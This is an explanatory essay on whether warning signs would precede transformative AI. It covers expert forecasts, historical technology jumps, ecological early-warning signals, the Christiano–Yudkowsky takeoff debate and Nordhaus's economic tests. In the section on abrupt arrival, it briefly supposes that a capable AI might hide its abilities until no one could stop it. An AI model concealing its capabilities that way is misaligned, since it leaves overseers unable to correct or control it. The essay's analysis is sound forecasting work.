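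Yudkowsky once tested AI researchers on this. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident would not happen within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky takes the silence as evidence that the panel had no model of progress behind its confidence. However, programs seem to have passed 80% only in 2019, so the prediction may have held, if narrowly.

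An expected warning sign can also turn out to be uninformative when it arrives. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to win at chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that it didn't. Yudkowsky argues that this is bound to happen often, because the first impressive tasks computers master will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought the Go program AlphaGo was better evidence because its methods were more general, but he says nobody knows whether such a victory reliably comes ten years before AGI.

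All of these stories suffer from selection bias. Yudkowsky chose flight and nuclear energy because experts had been proved wrong about them, and nobody collects the cases where an expert said "fifty years" and was right. He concedes that people also said it when it was true. His cases therefore show that leading experts can be badly wrong two or three years ahead, but not how often this happens.

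### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky also thinks many people are waiting for a signal that makes it socially acceptable to worry. He bases this on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and, after a few minutes, let white smoke in through a vent in the wall. They ended the test if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, by which time it had filled the room.

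| Who was in the room | Number of tests | Tests in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had acted as the lone students did, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups, rather than the observed 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

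Most of the students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam. Latané and Darley thought each had looked at the others, seen calm faces, and concluded that there was no danger. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. He thinks a fire alarm removes it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm. Prominent researchers have named three signs that would convince them AGI is near: they can see how to build it with their current tools, their work no longer feels difficult, and their systems impress them as a person would. Yudkowsky expects the first two almost never to appear before AGI does, and thinks the third would mean that AGI had already arrived.

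Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research project AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but rejects the idea that fire alarms work by letting everyone know that everyone else knows. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the participant surrounded by actors stayed seated. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that alarms instead work mainly by waking people, by being unbearably loud, and by giving people in dormitories and schools an order to obey.

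Her larger point is that people usually become concerned without any alarm. One person remarks on a smell, another goes to look, and the level of worry rises or falls as they report back. She gives several examples:

- A few biologists began to worry about experiments with recombinant DNA, and their concern grew, against opposition from colleagues, until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss limits.
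- In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals destroy ozone. Several countries then banned them, but smaller groups had been investigating for some time.
- Concern about climate change and Covid rose without any moment at which everybody agreed.
- The bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

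Grace says she knows little about the nuclear case, and she looked for examples among risks that did attract concern, which leaves out any that people ignored until too late. Her examples still refute the claim that people act only after an alarm. They are weaker evidence about when an invention will arrive, since they concern harms that scientists had already identified.

The disagreement affects what a forecaster should infer from a lack of concern among experts. If Yudkowsky is right, experts will be about as divided two years before AGI as twenty years before, so a lack of consensus today is almost no evidence about how close AGI is. If Grace is right, concern should rise gradually as the evidence accumulates, and the absence of any rise would be mild evidence that the transition is not close. In either case, the forecaster does better to examine the evidence directly than to rely on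 other people's reactions to it.

### Jumps in past technological trends

Anecdotes about famous inventions can't show how common surprises are. AI Impacts tried to be more systematic by looking for sudden jumps in measures of technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies where such jumps might have happened. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for pictures of abrupt graphs, and offered a reward, which Discover magazine reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for data and finished investigating 38 trends in about 21 areas. Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined, many for lack of data.

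Researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine brings it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump represents 95 years of progress. A jump of at least ten years counted as substantial, and one of at least a hundred as large. Because progress can easily seem to depart from a trend when the data are noisy or sparse, a researcher also judged whether each jump broke clearly with what came before, and called those that did "robust".

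AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, reports 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one, and the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

| Event | What jumped |
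|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message |
| SS Great Eastern, launched 1858 | Size of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
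| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they call their 32% figure a loose upper bound on the share of all trends that jump. The true share depends on the trends they left out. If there were nine ordinary trends for each one they studied, and 3% of the ordinary ones contained a large robust jump, the overall share would be about 6%. They also examined some trends for only part of their history, which makes the figure too low, but by less.

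The result also depends on the curve they extended. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight line or steady exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates as warship growth had. The measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power per weight, but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. A commenter on the forum post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people can pick a time window and a measure to fit whatever story they prefer, and thinks they do this to explain away real jumps.

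Grace shows that forecasters could sometimes have anticipated the jumps from other evidence. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but could fly only a few hundred feet. They became faster each year without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, those years of improvement showed up in the record all at once, and the new speed was four times that of the fastest liner. Missiles are an even clearer case. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was certain to break the record by a huge margin. Someone following the improvement of rockets could have predicted this jump, even though there was no sign of it in the speed record.

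By a generous count, outsiders had some advance sign of eight of the ten events. Engineers had failed once before they laid the first Atlantic cable, and that cable had worked briefly before they laid the second. People could watch the Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge being built. Aeroplanes and rockets were visibly improving, physicists had published the basis of nuclear weapons in 1939, and a related ceramic had surprised researchers the year before the 1987 superconductor. The exceptions are the Paris Gun, which the German army developed in secret, and the pyramid, for which no one knows whether there was a sign. If the sign had to appear at least five years ahead, the count falls to about five, since work on the ship and the bridge began only about four years before they were finished. Both counts rely on hindsight about what each sign meant.

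Two other findings are relevant to a transition of the whole economy. First, jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures (4.6 substantial jumps per trend against 0.7). This is some reason to expect broad measures to move more smoothly, though few of the trends measured an industry or a society. Second, in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming.

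### Whether anyone could see the Industrial Revolution

Of these cases, only the Industrial Revolution was a transition on the scale that forecasters care about, and its economic signs were late and faint. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output per head grew by about 0.3% a year from 1700 to 1760 and about 0.2% from 1760 to 1800, when inventors were introducing the new spinning machines and steam engines. Growth reached about 0.5% between 1800 and 1830 and about 2% only after that. Earlier estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had put growth between 1800 and 1830 at 1.6%. Historians with two centuries of hindsight can differ by a factor of three, so a contemporary could hardly have noticed the change. In Hanson's growth modes, too, the transition to industry was far more gradual than the transition to farming.

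Wages responded later still. Robert Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Charles Feinstein found that the living standard of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen also argues that British wages were already high compared with the price of coal before 1760, which gave inventors a reason to replace workers with machines. If so, the level of wages would have been an early sign even without a rise. But Judy Stephenson found from the accounts of London building firms that workers received 20 to 30% less than the figures in the usual wage series.

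Nobody at the time could have consulted such figures. Britain held its first census in 1801, and economists did not compile national accounts until the twentieth century. The historian E. A. Wrigley points out that the leading economists of the day failed to notice an industrial revolution and held theories that ruled one out. In 1776, Adam Smith expected a country's growth to stop once it had fully used its opportunities.

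Some narrower signs were visible. Steam engines had been pumping out mines since 1712, and British mills used roughly twenty times as much cotton in 1800 as in 1760. But similar signs had often been false alarms. Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist, has described many earlier periods of rapid growth and invention, including Song dynasty China and the Dutch Golden Age, and all of them faded. An observer in 1780 who knew that history would have had good reason to expect the cotton boom to fade too. If she had seen no boom in any industry, however, she would have had some reason to think no transition was under way.

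### A test from ecology and climate

Ecologists and climate scientists have used more data and better mathematics to study the warning signs of critical transitions, in which a system such as a lake or an ice sheet shifts quickly from one state to another. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) gives a general reason to expect a warning. Many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

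Suppose a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains after one period, and each period adds a new random shock with variance s². The correlation between consecutive observations is then *a*, and the variance of the series is s²/(1 − *a*²). That variance is 1.3 times s² if half of each disturbance remains, 5.3 times if 90% remains, and 50 times if 99% remains. So a researcher can look for consecutive measurements that become more alike and swings that become wider, without knowing much about the system.

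Early results were impressive. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) examined eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past and found slowing before all of them. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake, compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby, and saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

But the theory applies only to systems that lose stability gradually. A large random shock can also push a system from one state to another while the system's stability stays the same, and then there is no slowing to detect. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010) concluded from an ice core that such shocks caused the sudden warmings of the last ice age. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2013) made the theoretical case in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*.

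The same two researchers found a bias in how others had tested the signals. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), they simulated systems whose stability never changed and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The usual statistics often showed a warning before these collapses too, because a system that drifts into collapse by chance has just moved in one direction for a long time, which looks like slow recovery. Studies that include only collapsed systems will therefore find warnings even where nothing was losing stability. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues (2023) later tested the indicators on plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most of the indicators did no better than chance.

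This bias doesn't carry over to technology in a simple way. The detection probability is how often a sign precedes a transition, so a sample made up only of transitions is the right one for estimating it. A forecaster can't estimate the false-alarm rate from that sample, but that rate usually matters less when a sign is missing. The main risk to her estimate of the detection probability is how she picks the transitions and signs. The estimate will be too low if she picks transitions that surprised people, as Yudkowsky did, and too high if she searches the years before each transition until she finds something that looks like a sign.

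### The detection probabilities that history supports

For a transition due within five years, the record supports very different figures for different signs.

| Sign | Historical record | Plausible detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth or rising wages across the economy | Not visible when the Industrial Revolution began | 0 to 0.3 |
| Leading experts agree that it is near | Absent for flight in 1901 and for nuclear energy in early 1939 | 0 to 0.25 |
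| Published technical steps that a specialist would recognise | Present for flight, absent for the reactor, present for about five of the ten large jumps | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The upper limits in the first two rows come from Laplace's rule, which gives a 1/3 chance of success after one failure in one case and a 1/4 chance after two failures in two cases. In the third row, five successes in ten cases give a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.81. The true uncertainty is larger because these calculations assume a fair sample, and the cases are not one.

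With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the absence of a sign with a detection probability of 0.2 lowers a 10% estimate to 8.6%, and the absence of one with a detection probability of 0.8 lowers it to 2.3%. More historical cases would narrow this range somewhat, but much of it comes from differences between the cases. The researchers who built the first reactor depended on a discovery that no one could have scheduled, while aeroplanes and rockets visibly improved for years. Counting past cases can't show which of these a future transition will resemble, because that depends on how the technology works.

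## Whether the transition would show itself in advance

A transition is gradual if weaker, visible versions of it come first, and abrupt if they don't. A forecaster who finds no sign of a coming transition should lower her estimate a lot if she expects it to be gradual, but barely change it if she expects it to be abrupt.

For AI, this is an old dispute about "takeoff", which AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that takeoff would be gradual in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on it in September 2021, and the two then argued for hours online. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

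### Christiano's case for gradual arrival

Christiano argues that because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, someone will build an AI that could raise world output by perhaps half in a year before anyone builds one that could double it. He expects the gap between the two to be years, not months or decades.

Investors have a reason to fund less powerful but still transformative AI first. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone else could probably have raised half as much to train a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano thinks the history of technology supports this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

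He also proposed counting arrival as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. He called gradual arrival "slow takeoff", but it would count as moderate on the scale of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

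A transition can pass the test and still give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of AI that can perfectly replace human workers and whose output triples every year. The table follows that example, with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
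| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and any growth in human output completes the doubling, so this transition counts as gradual. Yet at the end of year 1 the extra growth is small enough to be mistaken for a good year, and four years later the economy has nearly quadrupled. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, total output would have risen by only half when the first one-year doubling began, and the same kind of transition would not count as gradual.

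People also need time to accept that a trend has changed. A participant in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines American output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. An observer would concede that growth might have entered a new mode only at the end of the seven-year doubling. If doubling times kept halving, the first doubling in under a year would begin about five years later.

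### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt arrival

Yudkowsky predicts that after any sudden takeoff, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to it. But he argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines had no engines and could only glide, rather than flying under power at a lower speed. He says no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's, although chimpanzees have made no progress towards reaching the moon.

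A nuclear reactor shows how this can happen even when the underlying physics changes smoothly. Each generation of splitting atoms causes the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if the factor is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may cross a similar threshold, so that a system slightly below it achieves little and one slightly above it improves very fast.

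He also expects that any precursors won't show up in economic statistics. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay before anyone can buy it is regulatory, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly affect output. In his main scenario, growth stays near its usual rate until an AI kills everyone. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until no one could stop it, which would remove another possible sign.

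Christiano answered that AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly because developers will select for it, which evolution never did with chimpanzees. He also expected AI research to speed up gradually. Some system would make the whole field twice as fast, another doubling might take six more months, and the one after that three. He saw no reason why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them still took a year.

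Much of the disagreement is about where the decisive work will happen. Christiano expects it in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars, where competitors have found most of the easy improvements. Yudkowsky expects an odd prototype from outside the main area of investment, as when a small team at DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo while far larger sums went into other software. Christiano replied that AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field of small projects, and that this can't happen again once everyone is spending heavily. His reply works if investors recognise the right path early. Yudkowsky's examples show that they sometimes don't, but he chose them for that reason, so they don't show how often it happens.

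### What each theory predicts beforehand

| What to watch | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Probably a year of 10% growth, and later a four-year doubling | Close to trend until the end, most likely |
| Investment | Hundreds of billions of dollars for automating AI research, and trillions for AI overall | Possible, but mainly where regulators can't block the profits |
| AI research | AI speeds up the whole field step by step | A prototype may matter before anyone has used its predecessors widely |
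| A single product, such as a coding assistant | Modest value at first, then steady growth | Anything from five years of stagnation to a sudden leap |

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into a bet and failed. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but he had no comparable early sign to offer for his own. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted wild events at the end and nothing unusual before then, so no observation could count against him.

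In 2023 a forum commenter who favoured gradual arrival quantified this complaint. Suppose that under abrupt arrival, yearly revenue from general AI systems peaks between $10 million and $10 trillion before takeoff, and is equally likely to peak in each of the six tenfold ranges. Four of those ranges lie above $1 billion, so revenue would have a two-thirds chance of reaching that level under abrupt arrival, while under gradual arrival it would be nearly certain to. Seeing revenue reach $1 billion should therefore move the odds towards gradual arrival by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

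A defender of abrupt arrival objected that his theory does not predict the revenue of earlier AI, just as the conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium. He added that revenue of $1 billion was never in doubt, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry. His second point is stronger, because reaching a level that both sides expected is not evidence for either. But someone who believes in abrupt arrival must think that earlier AI will fall short of transforming the economy, and should be able to say roughly how far it will get.

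Developments since 2021 fit Christiano's predictions about coding better than a sudden jump. He had expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually until they sped up programming considerably. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, after several years of fast but largely steady progress. Yudkowsky had not ruled this out, but a theory that allows almost any outcome gives less probability to each one, so his should lose some credibility relative to Christiano's.

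### What later models add

Davidson's compute-centric model supports neither picture completely. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the forecast, AI takes only about three years to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. People often merge discontinuous progress with very fast progress, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates them. Progress is discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, as in Hanson's history of the economy, but it can also be very fast along a single accelerating curve, as in Roodman's.

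Economists have since worked out when AI's contribution to AI research would keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 0.3% through the first effect and 0.5% through the second. The total of 0.8% is below 1%, so growth in efficiency slows down. If more capable AI raises the second figure to 0.8%, the total is 1.1% and growth speeds up by itself.

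This threshold resembles Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, but crossing it need not be dramatic. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by 7% if the total is 0.9 and rises by 7% if the total is 1.1, so the two paths would be hard to tell apart at first. Chan and colleagues also note that a single training run can take three months or more, while a generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second. They calculate that after full automation of AI research, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They use estimates from past data and assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing for experiments, becomes a bottleneck.

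A year and a half would be gradual for the company's own researchers, but perhaps abrupt for everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which the economy takes them up. If takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, most of the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before outsiders saw any economic effect. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills needed for AI research while its broader skills lag behind. A gradual transition would therefore give forecasters advance warning only if they could see what was changing gradually.

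The 2026 review also describes a bottleneck view, in which constraints keep capabilities from ever improving that fast. If this view is right, AI may do more and more of the research without leading to a transition. Someone who gives the view some weight should assume a higher false-alarm rate for signs such as the share of code that AI writes.

### A forecast that allows for both theories

A forecaster can give weight to both theories. Suppose she gives a transition within ten years a 10% chance, with 7% for gradual arrival and 3% for abrupt arrival. This split is close to Christiano's own, since *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, reports that he still gives fast takeoff about one chance in three. Suppose also that the chance of her warning sign being visible by now is 70% if a gradual transition is coming, 10% if an abrupt one is coming, and 5% if neither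 is. These probabilities are invented. Among 1,000 equally likely futures, the numbers are as follows.

| Next ten years | Futures | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual transition | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Abrupt transition | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| No transition | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| All | 1,000 | 97 | 903 |

If the sign is missing, 903 futures remain and 48 of them contain a transition, so her estimate falls from 10% to 5.3%. Of those 48 transitions, 27 are abrupt, so the chance that a transition would be abrupt, if one comes, rises from 30% to 56%.

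Abrupt transitions make up a larger share of the remaining probability of a transition only because gradual ones have become less likely. The chance of a gradual transition falls from 7% to 2.3%, while the chance of an abrupt one stays at 3%. Measures that would help only in a gradual transition therefore lose two thirds of their expected value, while measures against an abrupt one keep theirs. Someone who plans to prepare once signs appear is relying on the transition being gradual, and has less reason to do so after a search finds no signs.

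Kokotajlo has given roughly the reverse of Christiano's figures, with 70% on a fast takeoff. With that split, the same missing sign would lower a 10% estimate only to 7.8%, and abrupt arrival would make up 88% of the remaining chance. Two people who agree on the prior, on what the sign is, and that it is missing can therefore end up at 5.3% and 7.8%. If the sign does appear, both end up above 30%. The forecaster with the 7-to-3 split in favor of gradual arrival ends up at 54%, and abrupt arrival makes up only 6% of that.

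A missing sign counts most against gradual transitions that are due soon. Suppose the forecaster with the 7-to-3 split spreads her 10% evenly over the ten years, and that a gradual transition due within three years would already show the sign with probability 0.95. If the sign is missing, her estimate for those three years falls from 3% to about 1%, and abrupt transitions make up 89% of what remains. Her estimate for gradual transitions late in the decade would fall much less, because many of them would not have produced the sign yet.

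### Effects and drivers

The signs discussed so far are mostly effects of a transition, such as growth, revenue or faster research. Karnofsky prefers to watch the quantities whose rise would bring the transition about. His analogy is a pan of water that has been heated from 70°F to 150°F. There are no bubbles, but the water will boil if it reaches 212°F. The lack of bubbles is no evidence against boiling later, because water at 150°F doesn't bubble whether or not it will later boil. If the temperature had stopped rising, that would be strong evidence against it.

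He gives the early weeks of COVID-19 as an example. In January 2020 few people were ill and hospitals had room, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people predicted from them that schools would close and hospitals would fill. If cases double every four days, they grow about a thousandfold in forty days, and hospitals look normal for most of that time.

Karnofsky turned to drivers because he doubted that forecasters could get a clear schedule from AI's abilities. They could extend a trend, he wrote in 2021, if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam some time later, and so on up to research worthy of a Nobel Prize. But computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. AI might instead match insects on their hardest mental tasks, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it might not match a fourth-grader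 until very near the end of the process. Or it might first do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on.

Karnofsky adds that even a child's progress would confuse someone who had never seen a person grow up, because nothing an eight-year-old does shows that she is a third of the way to founding a company. Researchers also disagree about how important new results are, and he had often heard one call a result huge while another called it minor.

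The schedule based on task length has come closest of the possible schedules he described. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023 and now complete some that take experts hours or days. They still fail at other tasks that experienced people can do, so a forecaster who had waited for AI to gain abilities in the order people learn them would have misjudged both its progress and its remaining weaknesses.

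### When a threshold is known

A driver helps with dates only if the forecaster knows the level at which something happens. Thresholds range from well established to purely assumed.

People know the boiling point of water from watching it boil countless times, and they know what changes it. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. The limit for hospitals in 2020 was less exact, but anyone could count the beds and use the first outbreaks to estimate what share of patients would need one.

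Physicists could derive the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, a multiplication factor of 1, before anyone saw a reactor reach it in 1942. Fermi's group could also measure how far they were from it by building a series of small test piles. The first, in 1941, implied a factor of about 0.87, and purer materials and better designs then raised it. The visible effect, useful energy, was absent throughout, but people who knew the factor could tell that a working reactor was getting closer. Yudkowsky's best example of abrupt arrival is therefore also a case where the driver gave more than a year's warning to the few people with access to it.

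With AI, the most familiar driver is the amount of computing used in training, and its threshold is an assumption. Cotra's biological estimates, which Davidson borrowed for his computing model, put it anywhere from about 10²⁴ operations to about 10⁴¹. At the recent pace of three tenfold increases in five years, going from the lower figure to the higher would take 28 years. The largest training runs have already passed the lower figure without producing AGI. Davidson took that estimate to mean an even chance of AGI by that point, so this is only mild evidence against it. But it shows why extending the computing trend to an assumed threshold does not give a forecast as reliable as the one for water. A forecaster should spread her probability over the possible thresholds instead of picking one.

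Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is somewhere between the reactor's and this one. In their rough calibration, progress accelerates by itself if one more point on a standard index of AI capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. As with the reactor, theory implies a threshold and someone has tried to measure the distance to it. But the 15% depends on the model and on uncertain data, and no one has ever seen such a threshold crossed. A forecaster can treat the gap between 9% and 15% as some evidence that the acceleration hasn't begun, but she can't extrapolate a date from it the way Fermi's colleagues might have from theirs.

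### A checklist for a claimed absence

Five questions help decide how much weight to give a claim that a sign is missing. The table applies them to the claims that world output has not doubled within four years and that AI research has not begun to accelerate by itself.

| Question | No four-year doubling of output | No self-sustaining acceleration in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone name the sign in advance? | Yes, Christiano in 2018 | Yes, though the exact threshold dates from 2026 |
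| Is anyone measuring it? | Yes, statistical agencies | In part, with data that companies mostly keep |
| Could the instrument register it? | Yes, but only once most of the doubling has happened | Only roughly |
| Could someone hide it? | Hardly | Yes, inside a company |
| Does it lead or lag the transition? | It leads a one-year doubling if arrival is gradual, and may never come if arrival is abrupt | It would probably lead the economic effects |

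Naming the sign beforehand protects against hindsight. In the early 2020s, one blogger listed possible alarms for AGI with a probability for each and, for a few, the chance of a false alarm. For venture capitalists putting billions into brand-new AI companies, he gave 20% for a valid alarm and 15% for a false one. He admitted making the numbers up, but they are still useful because they commit him to treating such investments as weak evidence. About three years later, a reader went through the list and found one start-up that had raised $1 billion with almost no product, but judged that this alarm had not quite gone off. This suggests that even a written list needs exact thresholds.

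Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and uneven. Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders would most need to know, including how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how companies divide their research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

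The answers change the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, and the effect can be large. Suppose a sign occurs before 90% of transitions and in 10% of cases where none is due. If the sign were certain to be seen, its absence would lower a 10% estimate to 1.2%. But suppose the available measure has an 80% chance of registering the sign, and the company that holds the data has a 50% chance of publishing it. The detection probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36, and the false-alarm rate is 0.04, so the estimate falls only to 6.9%. If half of the transitions in the period are too far off to have produced the sign yet, the detection probability drops to 0.20 and the estimate falls to 8.5%.

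## Reading the economic signs: growth, productivity and interest rates

Sceptics about a coming transition often rely on economic figures because national accounts and bond prices are public, whereas a company can automate its research in private. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which economic ratios should change before a surge in growth and checked each of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that interest rates would already be high if investors expected a surge soon.

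### Nordhaus's growth model

Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but he points out that this need not speed up economic growth, because people can't eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs.

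The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If σ is above 1, when an input gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If σ is below 1, its share falls, and the inputs that are still scarce limit economic growth.

In his main model, firms make one product from labour and "information capital", whose productivity rises quickly. If markets are competitive and σ is constant, income divides as follows:

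capital income / labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at 1.25. At that value, the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's is proportional to the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, this ratio must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. At 15% growth a year, that takes 64 years. If σ were 2, a 36-fold rise would be enough, which would take 26 years. If σ were 0.8, capital's share would fall as effective capital per worker grew.

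The 80% level matters because in the simulation growth passes 20% a year at about that point. By then the economy consists mostly of machines making better machines, so the growth rate keeps rising. If the labour force is fixed and capital becomes 10% more productive each year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages take off too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although workers receive only a tiny share of income. Someone waiting for wages to fall would see no warning of this kind of transition.

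### The tests and their results

Nordhaus first looked for a milder effect, in which consumers shift their spending towards the goods that technology makes cheaper. In American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found a slight shift away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015.

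| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Time left if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its peak in the 1950s | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
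| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Other industries show hidden gains from better computers | No broad acceleration | Negative | |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss the value of digital products. If statisticians understated how much computers had improved, the industries that use computers would appear to have unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no general pattern of such gains.

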